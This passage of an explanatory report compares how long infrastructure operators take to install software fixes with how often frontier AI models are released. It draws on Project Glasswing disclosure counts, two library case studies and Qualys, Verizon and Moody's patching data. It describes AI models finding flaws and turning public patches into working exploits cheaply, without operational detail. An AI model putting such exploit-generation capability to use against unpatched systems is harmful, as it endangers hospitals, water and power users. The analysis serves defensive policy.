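# Patching times in critical infrastructure compared with the pace of frontier AI releases

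## The two timescales and why they are compared

Some AI models can now find software flaws and write code that exploits them. A developer that has trained such a model but not released it faces the question of how long it would have to wait for the operators of power grids, hospitals and water systems to protect them. The answer depends on two timescales. The first is how long it takes to install software fixes in working systems. Installation takes weeks in office networks and months or years in industrial equipment, and some devices are never fixed. The second is how often AI developers release more capable models, currently every few weeks or months. A claim such as "a three-month delay would let defenders patch" compares the two, so judging it requires a number for each.

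Developers do delay models, but not always to give infrastructure operators time to patch. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, announced a six-week delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the company was holding back the release of its latest model. Business Today's headline, *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, instead applied the delay to training, and the article treated postponed releases as a separate measure. In both accounts, Anthropic wanted the time for its own security and safeguards and did not present the delay as time for utilities to patch. A developer can test whether its own safeguards work, but it cannot inspect or update a water company's pumps.

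### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw, usually a piece of code. A patch is a software change that removes the flaw, and it protects a system only once somebody installs it. The patch lag is the time between a patch becoming available and its installation on a given system.

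In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, were leaked, exploited and patched within a few days. The security firm Calif and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had independently reported the flaws to PHP's developers in August, and the developers kept them confidential while they prepared a fix, according to Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). On 20 October the details leaked, along with a working exploit. Attacks began within hours, and the patch came out the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide*. By 27 October, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had confirmed that some of the attacks had succeeded (Jones, 2026, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation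 of PHP flaws*).

Although the patch existed, many servers were still open to attack. A scan found roughly 884,000 internet-facing machines on PHP 8.1 or older, versions that no longer receive routine updates. The scan did not count break-ins, and some owners may have applied the emergency fixes that PHP's developers issued for a few of the old versions. US agencies told anyone who could not update at once to take the affected systems offline, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws*. Several European governments did this with public websites. That advice is much harder for a water plant to follow than for a ministry, which can do without its website for a day.

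### Offices and industrial plant

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously damage public health, safety, security or the economy. The US government groups these systems into sixteen sectors, including energy, water, healthcare, transport, communications and finance.

Organisations in these sectors run two kinds of computer. Office IT (information technology) handles data such as email, billing and patient records. Operational technology (OT) monitors or controls physical processes. The main kind of OT is the industrial control system, which consists of the controllers, operator stations and networks that run an industrial process. A common component is the programmable logic controller, a small computer that energy, water and agricultural businesses use to control pumps and monitor processes (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in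 attacks*). Hospitals have both IT and OT, and the computer that holds a patient's record may be in the same room as the one that drives an infusion pump.

In ITPro's *An evolution in threat actor capabilities*, Andrew Costis of the security firm AttackIQ said that a break-in to a business system can expose data, while a break-in to a controller can interfere with manufacturing, energy or water operations. Controllers are also harder to take offline for updates. An office laptop can restart overnight, but a controller that runs a pump around the clock usually has to wait for a maintenance window, a planned period in which the operator may stop or change the equipment.

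Industrial equipment matters more to this question because outsiders can often reach it. In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Micah Steffenson of Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, attributes this to owners connecting power grids, water systems and hospitals for efficiency and putting off the security costs. In July 2026, CISA observed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The most common route in was a controller wired directly to a cellular modem. None of the attacks caused significant disruption. Operators may be able to fix such a weakness by removing the modem, without a patch, so the broader term "hardening" is useful. It covers anything that makes a system harder to attack,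 whether by patching, isolating, reconfiguring or replacing it.

### The argument for waiting

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available when it comes out. Anthropic attributes the hacking skill of its strongest 2026 models to their general ability to write code and reason, so a developer that sets out only to improve its models' programming may also make them better at hacking. This applies to any rival working on programming, whatever its views on security.

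The case for holding such a model back has four premises:

1. The model makes attacks cheaper, in money, time or skill.
2. A delay before general release gives defenders time.
3. Defenders use that time to harden their systems.
4. They finish hardening before attackers can get the same capability elsewhere.

There is decent evidence that AI makes attacks easier. In August 2026, US agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers. According to ITPro, CISA said AI greatly reduces the time and expertise such scripts require. A study from the research group Epoch AI, Lee (2026), *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, provides more controlled evidence. It tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet gone out to users. The model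 turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw is, so the days between its publication and installation are especially dangerous.

Firefox is a browser, so this result does not show what it would cost to attack a power station. The result also complicates the argument it supports. If a free model can already do this, a developer that withholds a better one does not reduce the existing threat. The first premise therefore has to be about how much cheaper an attack becomes with the new model than with the tools attackers already have.

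The second premise looks almost true by definition, and many people understood Anthropic's April 2026 decision to restrict a model in those terms. The software developer Simon Willison thought the restriction was necessary and understood the company to be saying that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a related "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last.

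But time alone does little for defenders who don't know what to fix. While a developer withholds a model, defenders elsewhere go without a tool that might help them find flaws. Developers have responded with restricted release, which gives access only to selected users, usually so that defenders can work with the model before the public can. OpenAI did this again in November 2026 with GPT-6 Cyber. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* lists Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco among the early users.

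Those are companies that make software and security products. They can write patches, which a utility then has to install. An essay in War on the Rocks counted governments and the operators of critical infrastructure among those left out of Anthropic's restricted release in April, although at least one operator, the bank JPMorganChase, was a partner. For a water company, the useful part of a delay may therefore start only when its suppliers have finished their patches.

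Defenders may not use the time they have. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations signed an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, urging every organisation to make cyber defence an immediate priority. Sabin (2026), in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*, noted that the signatories set no deadlines and committed no specific investment. The letter makes a realistic exception for operators who cannot patch without disrupting an essential service. It asks them to use compensating controls, which are protections used in place of a patch, such as isolating the device or filtering its traffic.

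Patching is slow even when defenders are willing to do it. Tal Kollender, founder of the security company Remedio, told Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos reveals a growing security gap*, that staff file tickets, patch systems one at a time and keep track of how everything connects, all while trying not to disrupt the business. Kollender sells products that speed this up, which is a reason to be cautious about her urgency, but her description of the work is hard to dispute.

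Attackers could also get the same capability from somebody else. The follower lag is the time until another developer's model, or a freely downloadable one, matches the model in question. Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, an opinion piece by a Vanderbilt University cybersecurity researcher, put open-weight models only months behind the closed frontier but gave no method for the estimate.

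Premises 3 and 4 are about how long operators take to harden their systems and how long it takes for the capability to appear elsewhere. Both durations can be measured, at least roughly, and both can affect how much protection a delay provides. Suppose a utility needs twelve months to harden its plant, and a rival will release an equally capable model in five months. If the developer holds its own model back for three months (the deployment delay) and attackers can use whichever model comes out first, the utility is exposed for nine months. If the developer waits eight months instead, attackers use the rival's model after five, and the utility is exposed for seven. The five extra months of delay reduce the exposure by two months, and waiting beyond the fifth month adds no protection unless the rival waits too.

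The fourth premise is also stricter than it needs to be. A delay that lets half of all hospitals finish patching still helps those hospitals. But describing the result as "defenders patched" would be a mistake, and the hospitals that did not finish may well be those with the oldest equipment and the smallest staff.

### From an old worry to a particular model

Concern about slow patching predates the models of 2026. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on advanced AI and national security, that critical infrastructure often suffers from patch lag, with software left unpatched for years and sometimes decades. They attributed this to systems that have to run without interruption, software that has outlived the company that made it, and equipment that works only with a particular old version. An attacker who learns of a flaw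 in such a system has a long time to use it.

The three authors proposed a strategy of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness rather than concluding that developers should wait. They argued that voluntary industry pauses could not change the fact that governments see AI as a route to military dominance. "Years and sometimes decades" is also too wide a range to settle an argument about three months. An office server and a thirty-year-old turbine controller need separate figures.

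The worry became urgent on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make it generally available. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes a general-purpose model that is better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that had already found thousands of serious ones. Anthropic gave access to a group of launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. These are Anthropic's claims about its own product, but it supported some of them by naming flaws that the software's maintainers had since fixed, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

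Anthropic compared the two timescales in its announcement, writing that defending the world's cyber infrastructure "might take years" while AI capabilities were likely to advance substantially "over just the next few months". Taken at face value, this means a delay of months would not be enough to finish the defensive work. Press accounts such as Goldman's described the restriction as a way to give defenders time, and it may have done that, but Anthropic did not promise to wait until the work was finished or until any share of systems had been patched. Its condition for offering models of this class widely was progress on safeguards that detect and block dangerous outputs.

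On the same day, the EPA (2026), the US environmental regulator, joined the FBI, CISA and the National Security Agency in warning that Iranian-affiliated attackers were exploiting operational technology at American drinking water and wastewater systems, in some cases disrupting it. Water utilities were already behind on patching when only a small group could use Mythos Preview, so a delay in its wider release had to give them time to fix old flaws as well as new ones.

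To find out how much time that is, we first need to measure how long makers take to release a patch after a flaw is discovered. We then need to measure how long operators take to install it, separately for office networks and industrial systems, and count the devices that will never get a patch. On the AI side, we start with the follower lag and the release interval, which is the time between two successive frontier models under a stated rule for what counts as a new one. We then look at the delays that developers have actually accepted. We need all of these measurements to compare a proposed delay with the time a particular kind of system needs.

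## From a discovered flaw to an available fix

Before a hospital or a water company can install a patch, other organisations have to complete several steps that it does not control. Somebody has to find the flaw, confirm it and report it to the software's maintainers, who then have to write a fix and publish it in a new version. Somebody also has to warn the public. If the software is a component of a larger product, the product's maker has to build the new version into its own software and test it.

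Makers of industrial and medical equipment often build their products on open-source libraries, packages of code that anyone may read and reuse. A library's maintainers, often volunteers, decide what goes into it. Programmers call the maintainers' copy "upstream" because changes there flow down into every product that uses the library.

### The steps and who controls them

| Step | Who controls it | What can hold it up |
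|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A researcher, a company or an attacker | Scarce expertise, though AI has made this much cheaper |
| Confirmation | The finder or an outside security firm | A person has to reproduce each finding |
| Private report | The finder | A queue of confirmed findings; maintainers who ask for a slower pace |
| Repair | The maintainers | Too few people; false reports; checking that the fix breaks nothing else |
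| Numbered release | The maintainers | Tests on every system the software supports |
| Public advisory | The finder, the maintainers and a coordinator such as CISA | An agreed period of secrecy; waiting for the release |
| Product build | The product's maker | Working out which products contain the library; conformance and safety tests |

Finders usually keep a flaw confidential while the maintainers prepare a fix, as with the PHP flaws before they leaked. The customary limit is 90 days. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), the company may allow 14 more days if a maintainer is making progress, and it aims for a fix within 7 days if attackers are already using a critical flaw. If a maintainer does not answer within 30 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and it publishes when the deadline passes. The deadline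 limits how long the finder stays silent but does not ensure that a volunteer maintainer will write a patch.

A product maker may not be able to use a fix as soon as it is written. Open-source maintainers usually work in public, so a fix can appear online the day it is written, but product makers generally want a numbered version that the maintainers have tested. OFFIS, the German institute behind the medical imaging toolkit DCMTK, tested version 3.7.0 on eight operating systems and with several generations of compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run, before releasing it. Tests on that scale take time even if the fix is small.

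The advisory is the public warning. It normally carries a CVE number, an identifier from a shared catalogue that operators and their security tools use to recognise the flaw.

### How many flaws get through

Anthropic has published counts for several of these steps. As part of Project Glasswing, its restricted release of Mythos Preview, the company used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic reported that by 22 May 2026 the model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those. They confirmed 1,587 as real flaws but only 1,094 as high or critical. A policy paper from Aspen Digital described all 1,587 as high or critical, which overstates the number of such flaws by 45%.

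Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, and that they had patched 75 of them. Anthropic had passed on 175 of the 530 without a human check because the maintainers asked it to, so the severity of those 175 is the model's estimate.

Counts that include less serious flaws are larger. Anthropic (2026) keeps a running total on a public dashboard, and the consultancy Luta Security recorded the dashboard's figures in May.

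| All severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched upstream | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reports | 6% | 12% |

The patched share doubled in five months, but the number of reports without a known patch also rose, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

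These shares understate how much maintainers eventually fix. In May, many reports were only weeks old, well within the 90-day period. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic misses some of these fixes because it has to search for them itself. Other reports describe no real flaw and will never lead to a patch; by November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check. Anthropic said the low count also reflects a genuine problem, the overload of maintainers.

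It is therefore fair to call the patched share a lower bound if Anthropic's records are accurate, which outsiders have found reasons to question. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the dashboard's September total of 421 patched flaws with Anthropic's list of individual findings, where he could find only 202. He also found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. The list had 2,736 entries then and has 7,349 now, so late updating may account for part of the mismatch. Anthropic explains in *About this dashboard* (2026) that three of its totals fell between October and November because it had removed duplicates and withdrawn findings.

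In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) thought in June that something about the data was "fishy" and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic now publishes individual findings once their disclosure period ends, but outsiders cannot yet check the rest.

Anthropic also reported that a high or critical flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but did not say how it calculated this. If the average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the 455 flaws that were still unpatched, which are likely to include those that take longest to patch.

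The security company Tuskira (2026), which sells tools for managing backlogs of unpatched flaws, converted the May figures into daily rates. Over the programme's first 63 days, it counted about 25 "verified" flaws reported and 1.5 repairs credited per day, a ratio of about 16.5 to one, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*. "Verified" is too strong, since Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the 1,596 reports unchecked. The ratio is also the inverse of the 6% patched share, so it has the same weakness of including reports that maintainers had barely had time to read.

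Between 22 May and 2 November, the dashboard's totals grew by about 21 reports and about 3 patches a day, or between six and seven reports for every patch. This estimate is rough because Anthropic removed duplicates. Repairs have sped up since Tuskira's estimate, but the backlog has kept growing.

### Why maintainers fall behind

Maintainers acknowledge reports quickly, with a median time of roughly five hours according to Tuskira. The delay comes afterwards, and several maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they need time to design patches.

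Maintainers spend part of their time on reports that lead nowhere. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in January 2026. The software engineer Abhinav Agarwal writes in *AI Sped Discovery, Not Delivery* that careless AI-generated reports had reduced the share that turned out to be real from above 15% to below 5%. Better tools reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Of five findings from Mythos Preview, curl's maintainers judged three to be false, one to be an ordinary bug and one to be a vulnerability. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings.

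AI can also draft fixes, but this has helped less than one might expect. Atkinson's *Security Stagflation* notes that entrants in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a 2025 competition for autonomous security systems, found 18 real flaws and patched 11. A Luta Security post, by someone who helped write the international standard for handling vulnerability reports, argues that people still have to check that a fix does not break something else. Patching is easier for organisations that repair their own code. Anthropic reported that customers had used its Claude Opus 4.7 model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributed the speed largely to customers fixing their own software, which did not require volunteers or coordinated disclosure.

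The people who describe published flaws also lack capacity. The US National Vulnerability Database adds details such as severity to CVE records. Its analysts processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, about 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Since April 2026 they have prioritized flaws that attackers are known to use, along with flaws in software used by the federal government and in certain critical software. FIRST, an association of security response teams, found that only about 7% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 were known to have been exploited or had more than a 10% predicted chance of exploitation. This finding, which Atkinson also reports, is the best argument against alarm because it means an operator can ignore most disclosed flaws. A maintainer cannot ignore unexamined reports in the same way, because somebody has to examine a flaw before anyone can rank it.

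In July the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for coordinating vulnerability reports. Aspen Digital found too little public detail to tell how Gold Eagle would validate patches, or whether it would help organisations that lack the resources to fix the flaws reported to them.

### Two infrastructure libraries in 2026

The repair was quick in two cases that affected infrastructure directly. In May 2026 Agarwal reported flaws in libIEC61850, which electrical substations use to exchange control and protection messages, and in DCMTK, which makers of imaging systems use to handle medical scans and patient worklists. Using AI-assisted review, he found the flaws in each library within a week. For DCMTK he needed only ordinary subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT and a manual check afterward, according to HIPAA Journal (2026). The maintainers of both libraries began publishing fixes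 within a day.

| 2026 | libIEC61850 | DCMTK |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | 7 May | 11 May |
| First public fix | 8 May | 12 May |
| Last of the fixes | 8 May | 29 May |
| CISA advisory | 23 July | 30 June |
| Numbered release with the fixes | 23 July | None by 30 June |
| First public fix to advisory | 76 days | 49 days |

*libIEC61850* (Agarwal, 2026) describes four flaws in a substation software library, all of which were fixed on the library's public development branch one day after Agarwal reported them. CISA reserved CVE numbers a month later, on 9 June, and on 3 July Agarwal told CISA and the maintainer that he would publish demonstration attack code once the advisory was out. The release, the advisory and the attack code all appeared on 23 July, so operators who learned of the flaws from the advisory had no time to patch before the code was public. Agarwal does not explain the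 76-day wait for the release.

CISA's records support the later dates. CISA (2026) listed the advisory in its bulletin of 23 July, and its entry in the CVE catalogue, MITRE's *Stack-based Buffer Overflow in MZ Automation libIEC61850* (2026), gives the same publication date and the June reservation. According to *CVE-2026-18582* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, another flaw fixed in the July release had no public record until 3 August, and an exploit was already public by then.

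The imaging case went wrong at a different step. Agarwal (2026) reported in *OFFIS DCMTK* that all the fixes were in the public code by 29 May, but that CISA's advisory came out a month later with no numbered version to install. In MITRE's *OFFIS DCMTK Toolkit Missing Release of Memory after Effective Lifetime* (2026), CISA pointed users to a snapshot of the development code and recommended the next release "once it becomes available". HIPAA Journal described the affected versions as those before 3.7.0, but CISA's entry includes 3.7.0 itself, so a hospital running 3.7.0 that relied on the article could have thought it was safe.

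Some downstream builders don't have to wait for a release. Debian (2026), which produces a free operating system, had adapted the fixes to its older copy of DCMTK by 7 July, a week after the advisory. A hospital that bought its imaging system usually cannot do this and has to wait for the system's maker.

The days in the table don't include the maker's own work. Agarwal calls the 76 days "only the first leg", because formal patch testing can begin only once a supported release exists. The maker then has to find out which of its products contain the library, build new versions and test them for conformance or safety. Neither case has public dates for this step, so these sources don't show when the first installable patch for a substation or scanner became available.

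### Fixes that are public before the warning

People can often work out a flaw by comparing the old and new lines of the public code change that fixes it. Attackers could study the libIEC61850 fixes for 76 days while most operators had no reason to know the fixes mattered.

Attackers have probably used such an opening before. In February 2025 Ivanti, which makes network appliances, shipped what looked like a routine update. According to Agarwal, the security firm Mandiant assessed that a group linked to China had likely studied the patch and was breaking into appliances by mid-March, weeks before Ivanti published its advisory.

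AI makes it easier to work out a flaw from its fix, as Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed. The software firm Lushbinary reports a similar result from Anthropic, where a model built each exploit from a public patch and a CVE number in under a day. A fix without an advisory has no CVE number, so an attacker must first pick it out from routine changes to the code. This gives some protection, but little if a model can easily read through thousands of changes. Agarwal says CISA reported no exploitation in either the libIEC61850 or the DCMTK advisory.

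Anthropic's policy of waiting 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details does not close this gap, because the repaired code is already public. Canonical's *Beyond Mythos* describes a safer process for the Ubuntu operating system, in which the company prepares and tests fixes in secret, then releases them with the public warning. This is harder for a small project that does all its work in the open.

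Agarwal suggests an interim advisory when the code for a fix has to become public before the fix is released. The advisory would also alert attackers, and operators would still have nothing to install, but it would help those who can isolate the affected system in the meantime. For a substation, that seems better than hoping attackers don't find the flaw through the public code.

### Where to start counting

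Help Net Security reports that most organisations begin serious work on a flaw once its advisory is public. Studies usually measure patch lag from about the same point, either the release of the patch or the publication of the advisory. If a utility had installed a patched product on 23 July, a study measuring from the advisory would have recorded a lag of zero, although the fix had been public for 76 days.

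Judging whether operators have enough time means counting the earlier steps too. For a flaw that nobody has found yet, these run from discovery to the product maker's patch. If the fix is already public, the count starts on the day it appeared. The product maker's step needs to be added separately only when a study starts with the finished product's patch, because a study that starts with the library's release already includes it.

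The two cases show that seven to eleven weeks can pass between a public fix and its warning, even when the maintainers respond within a day. They do not establish a typical delay to add to installation time, because Agarwal found both sets of flaws himself and used them to argue that delivery is slow. Tuskira estimates three to five months from private report to installed fix in ordinary companies, but that figure adds up assumed times for each stage, including installation, and was not measured.

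Even so, the customary 90 days of secrecy last about as long as a three-month deployment delay. If defenders found a flaw on the first day of the delay and the maintainers took the full 90 days to fix it, operators would get the patch when the delay ended at the earliest.

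## How long enterprises take to install a fix

Published figures for how long operators take to install a usable patch differ by a factor of almost ten. In 2026, three large data sets put the median for flaws that attackers already use at 9, 43 and 87 days. All three can be right because they measure different things. They mostly describe office IT.

Four questions help in reading any time-to-patch figure:

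1. When does the clock start? It may start when somebody discloses the flaw, when the maker releases a patch, when CISA adds the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), or when a scanner first finds it on a particular machine.
2. What counts as finished? Fixing one machine may be enough, or the organisation may have to fix every machine that has the flaw.
3. Which systems does the study count?
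4. What does the study do with machines that nobody has fixed yet?

As with Anthropic's two-week average, leaving out the unfinished cases can make patching look faster than it is.

### Reading a survival curve

A hypothetical company has ten servers with the same flaw. Staff patch seven of them, on days 1, 3, 5, 7, 12, 20 and 45 after a scanner finds the flaw. The other three are still unpatched when the study ends on day 91.

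The median time for the seven finished repairs is 7 days, but six of the ten servers were still vulnerable at the end of day 7. A survival curve avoids this problem by counting all ten servers and plotting the share still unpatched on each day after the starting event.

| Day | 0 | 7 | 12 | 28 | 91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers still unpatched | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Share still unpatched | 100% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% |

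The curve reaches 50% on day 12, so the median time to install the fix across all ten servers is 12 days. The company has still not finished, if finishing means removing the flaw from the whole company.

The curve is also more useful than a median for judging a proposed delay. For a delay of three months, it shows that 30% of the servers are still vulnerable on day 91.

The right-hand end of a curve needs some care because a flaw that appeared two months before the data end has only two months of patching history. If many cases are that recent, the share "still open after a year" depends on how the study treats them.

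### What Verizon, Qualys and Moody's measured

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully remediated 26% of KEVs in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to full resolution rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation also had more KEVs to patch, 16 compared with 11, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*.

Organisations finished patching only 26% of these flaws, so they can't have patched half of them within 43 days. The 43-day median therefore almost certainly covers only the finished cases, like the 7 days in the example. Saying that companies patch exploited flaws in 43 days leaves out the roughly three quarters that they didn't finish patching.

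Sources that repeat the figure also describe it differently. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) calls it the median "time-to-patch", which could easily mean the time to patch one machine. Atkinson calls it a mean, which would normally be much higher than the median because a few very slow repairs raise it.

The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records. Each record covers one instance, Qualys' term for one KEV on one machine. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) contains the survival curves, which measure time from when CISA lists the flaw. Each year runs from November to October, so "2025" ends in October 2025.

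| Share of instances still open | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| Day 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Day 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| Day 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| Day 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

Patching improved substantially up to 2024, then fell back to roughly its 2023 level. The 9% at the end of the 2025 curve represents about 47 million instances. Qualys regards most of these as abandoned because the curve hardly moved after day 280. That may be partly right, but 47 million is also roughly the number of 2025 instances that were open when the data ended, and many of those had been observable for less than a year. Some instances in the flat tail may have been repaired after the data ended.

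The 9-day figure comes from the same records and is the median time from a scanner first finding a flaw on a machine to the flaw's removal, counting only fixed machines. It was 9 days in both 2024 and 2025, although the survival curve got worse. The average for fixed machines fell from 32.0 days to 23.6. Qualys takes this as evidence that teams were working faster, but the average excludes unpatched machines, so it can fall while their number grows.

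A third analysis, by the credit-rating agency Moody's, used February 2026 data from Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' cybersecurity, on flaws disclosed in the previous two years. The median time from public disclosure to patch was 87 days for known exploited flaws and 107 days for the rest, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. About half of the exploited flaws were still unpatched after three months, so the 87-day median appears to include flaws that had not yet been patched.

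| Median for exploited flaws | Clock starts | Finished when | Unfinished cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualys, 9 days | A scanner finds the flaw on a machine | That machine no longer has the flaw | Left out |
| Verizon, 43 days | Not stated in Verizon's summary | The organisation has fully resolved the flaw | Apparently left out |
| Moody's, 87 days | Public disclosure | The flaw is patched | Apparently kept in |

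The ten servers show how the same work can produce such different numbers. If the flaw had been public for 60 days before the scanner found it, the median would be 7 days from detection for the servers that staff fixed, and 72 days from disclosure for all ten.

The results also depend on which systems are counted. Qualys counts every machine separately, so a flaw on millions of office computers outweighs one on a few thousand servers. The median repair took 232 days for a flaw in Cisco IOS XE, the software on many network routers and switches, and 530 days for one in ActiveMQ, which passes messages between business applications. Tenable grouped KEVs by type of product and found that in nearly every group more than half of the affected machines were unpatched. Grouping by product gives rarer systems much more weight, which helps explain why Qualys found that organisations had closed 91% of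 instances in 2025.

The Qualys curve suggests that about a fifth of instances would remain open after a three-month delay if the patch were ready and CISA listed the flaw on the first day. Moody's figures, which count from disclosure, suggest about half. Both estimates may be too favourable because they concern flaws that attackers are already using. Many of the flaws that defenders find during a delay would not be on CISA's list, since nobody has used them yet. For those flaws, the 107-day median is the better guide, and more than half would still be open after 90 days.

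None of these data sets is a representative sample of infrastructure operators. Qualys' customers include most of the world's hundred largest companies, which can afford staff and tools that a small water utility can't.

### Why the age of a backlog is not a patching speed

In September 2026 the security company Detectify published data on how long critical and high-severity flaws had been open on the internet-facing systems of 1,293 customers. In the US, 86% of the flaws still open were more than 90 days old. The share was 92% in the UK and 97% in the Nordic countries, according to Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*.

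A snapshot can make it look as if companies almost never patch within 90 days even when they usually do, because it contains only the flaws that are still open, and old ones accumulate. Suppose a team receives ten flaws a month, fixes nine within a week and never fixes the tenth. After two years its backlog contains 24 flaws, of which about 21 (88%) are more than 90 days old.

Detectify's own results show the same effect. Nordic customers had the oldest backlog but had also closed the largest share of the serious flaws ever found on their systems, 31.9%, compared with 20.7% in the US and 18.6% in the UK. They appear to fix more flaws but leave some unfixed for a long time. Help Net Security notes that some of these may be left deliberately, for example on a system that is about to be retired.

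A better measure of speed is the share of flaws that organisations resolve within 90 days of detection. Detectify's public-sector customers resolved 8.3% of their critical and high-severity flaws within 90 days, the lowest share of the five sectors it measured. Manufacturers resolved 23.9%, financial firms 30.6%, technology companies 37.4% and consumer brands 46.2%. The public-sector figure is worrying for infrastructure because public bodies run many water systems and hospitals, but it covers only Detectify's customers and should not be generalised to all utilities.

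### Has patching reached a speed limit?

Verizon's report suggested that the Qualys data might be a first measurement of a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on how fast any process that depends on human decisions and scheduled changes can go (Abbasi, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Alex Pinto, the report's lead author, was less cautious when he presented it. According to IT Brew, he said "We have reached the speed of light" and called it impossible to patch faster.

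In each of the four years, between 58% and 64% of instances were still open one week after detection, while the yearly number of instances rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million. That stability is the best evidence for a limit on how quickly enterprises can patch. Qualys concludes that teams worked as fast as ever but could not keep up with the load.

The numbers don't fit that explanation well. Within seven days of CISA's listing, organisations had closed about 27 million instances in 2022 and about 168 million in 2025. If teams had already been at full capacity in 2022, they could hardly have closed six times as many three years later. Instance counts also overstate the work, because one update can fix the same flaw on thousands of machines. The median organisation's KEV workload rose by less than half between 2024 and 2025.

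A steady share suggests that the delay is more likely to be waiting time. Organisations must test and approve each patch, then wait for a suitable moment to install it. Those steps can take just as long for a hundred machines as for ten thousand. The wait can be hard to shorten, but organisations set much of it themselves.

Patching after a CISA listing became slower between 2024 and 2025. Among instances still open on the day CISA listed the flaw, 34% were open four weeks later in 2024, and 41% in 2025. This also weakens the claim that effort held steady, which relies on the 9-day median for finished repairs. Part of the slowdown may be due to scanners finding the flaws later, since the first-week share counted from detection rose by only two points.

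Some organisations fix flaws early, which is also evidence against a universal limit. In 2025 they fixed 63.7 million instances, or 12.1% of the total, before CISA listed the flaw. Qualys treats these repairs as proof that well-run teams can anticipate attacks. However, many may have been ordinary updates, because CISA sometimes lists very old flaws that organisations could have fixed years earlier without anticipating an attack. In August 2026 it gave agencies two weeks to fix a flaw with a 2015 CVE number, according to ComplianceHub (2026).

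Abbasi (2026) says in *Threat Research Report*, a summary of Qualys' study, that 15% of "organizations" had patched by the time of the listing. In the study, that figure is a share of machines. We can't infer from it how many organisations patched early, because a company may patch its laptops promptly and leave its servers for months.

Qualys sells the automated patching it recommends, which doesn't make its data wrong but is a reason to question its conclusion that better staffing and tools cannot close the gap. Verizon drew a milder lesson from much the same evidence: "Refinement, not revolution". Pinto recommended dividing networks into separate parts so that a break-in cannot spread, which helps even when a patch is late.

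The share of exploited flaws that large organisations fixed within a week of detection hardly changed between 2022 and 2025. The data do not establish a fixed limit, because it is still unknown whether processes other than those used in that period could raise the share.

### What holds up an installation

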